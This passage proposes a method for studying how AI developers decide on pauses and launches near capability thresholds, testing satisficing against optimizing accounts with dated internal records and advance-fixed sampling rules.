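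The other study would follow decisions as they happened, as Simon and his colleagues did. It would need access to dated drafts, test reports, meeting notes and messages. Such access has a precedent, since the Associated Press reported that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff about the speed of its research. Outside evaluators who already have employee-like access could do the study under a confidentiality agreement.

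The researchers would select decisions by a rule fixed in advance, such as every test result within a certain distance of a capability threshold. The sample would then include unannounced pauses and launches that went ahead, which are missing from any list of announced pauses. For each decision, they would record when the first sign of danger appeared, who knew about it, when each option first appeared in writing, whether anyone estimated the chance or cost of a disaster, and when staff stopped proposing alternatives. Two people would classify the records separately, without seeing the final decision.

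One simple test is whether a developer chose the last option it examined. A satisficer stops at the first acceptable option, so it usually chooses the last one it examined. An optimizer that compares three options in no particular order would choose the last about a third of the time. In twelve such decisions, it would choose the last option about four times, and the chance of it doing so nine or more times is about 0.4%.

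An optimizer with search costs might also stop early, so the researchers would compare decisions with different stakes but the same requirements. If the lab examined more alternatives when its own documents described a worse possible disaster, that would favor the optimizing account. If it examined the same number regardless of the stakes and stopped at the first option that met the requirements, that would favor satisficing.

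*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports Bennett and Snyder's warning that a common statistical method, which relates a firm's performance to its running total of past failures, can appear to show learning where there is none. A study of whether labs learn from incidents would therefore be safer if it followed particular repairs through the records instead of counting incidents.

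Staff write differently when they expect researchers to read their messages, and a manager may add rejected options to a memo afterwards to make a decision look well considered. The study should start with decisions made before the lab agreed to take part, and use time-stamped drafts instead of the final memos.
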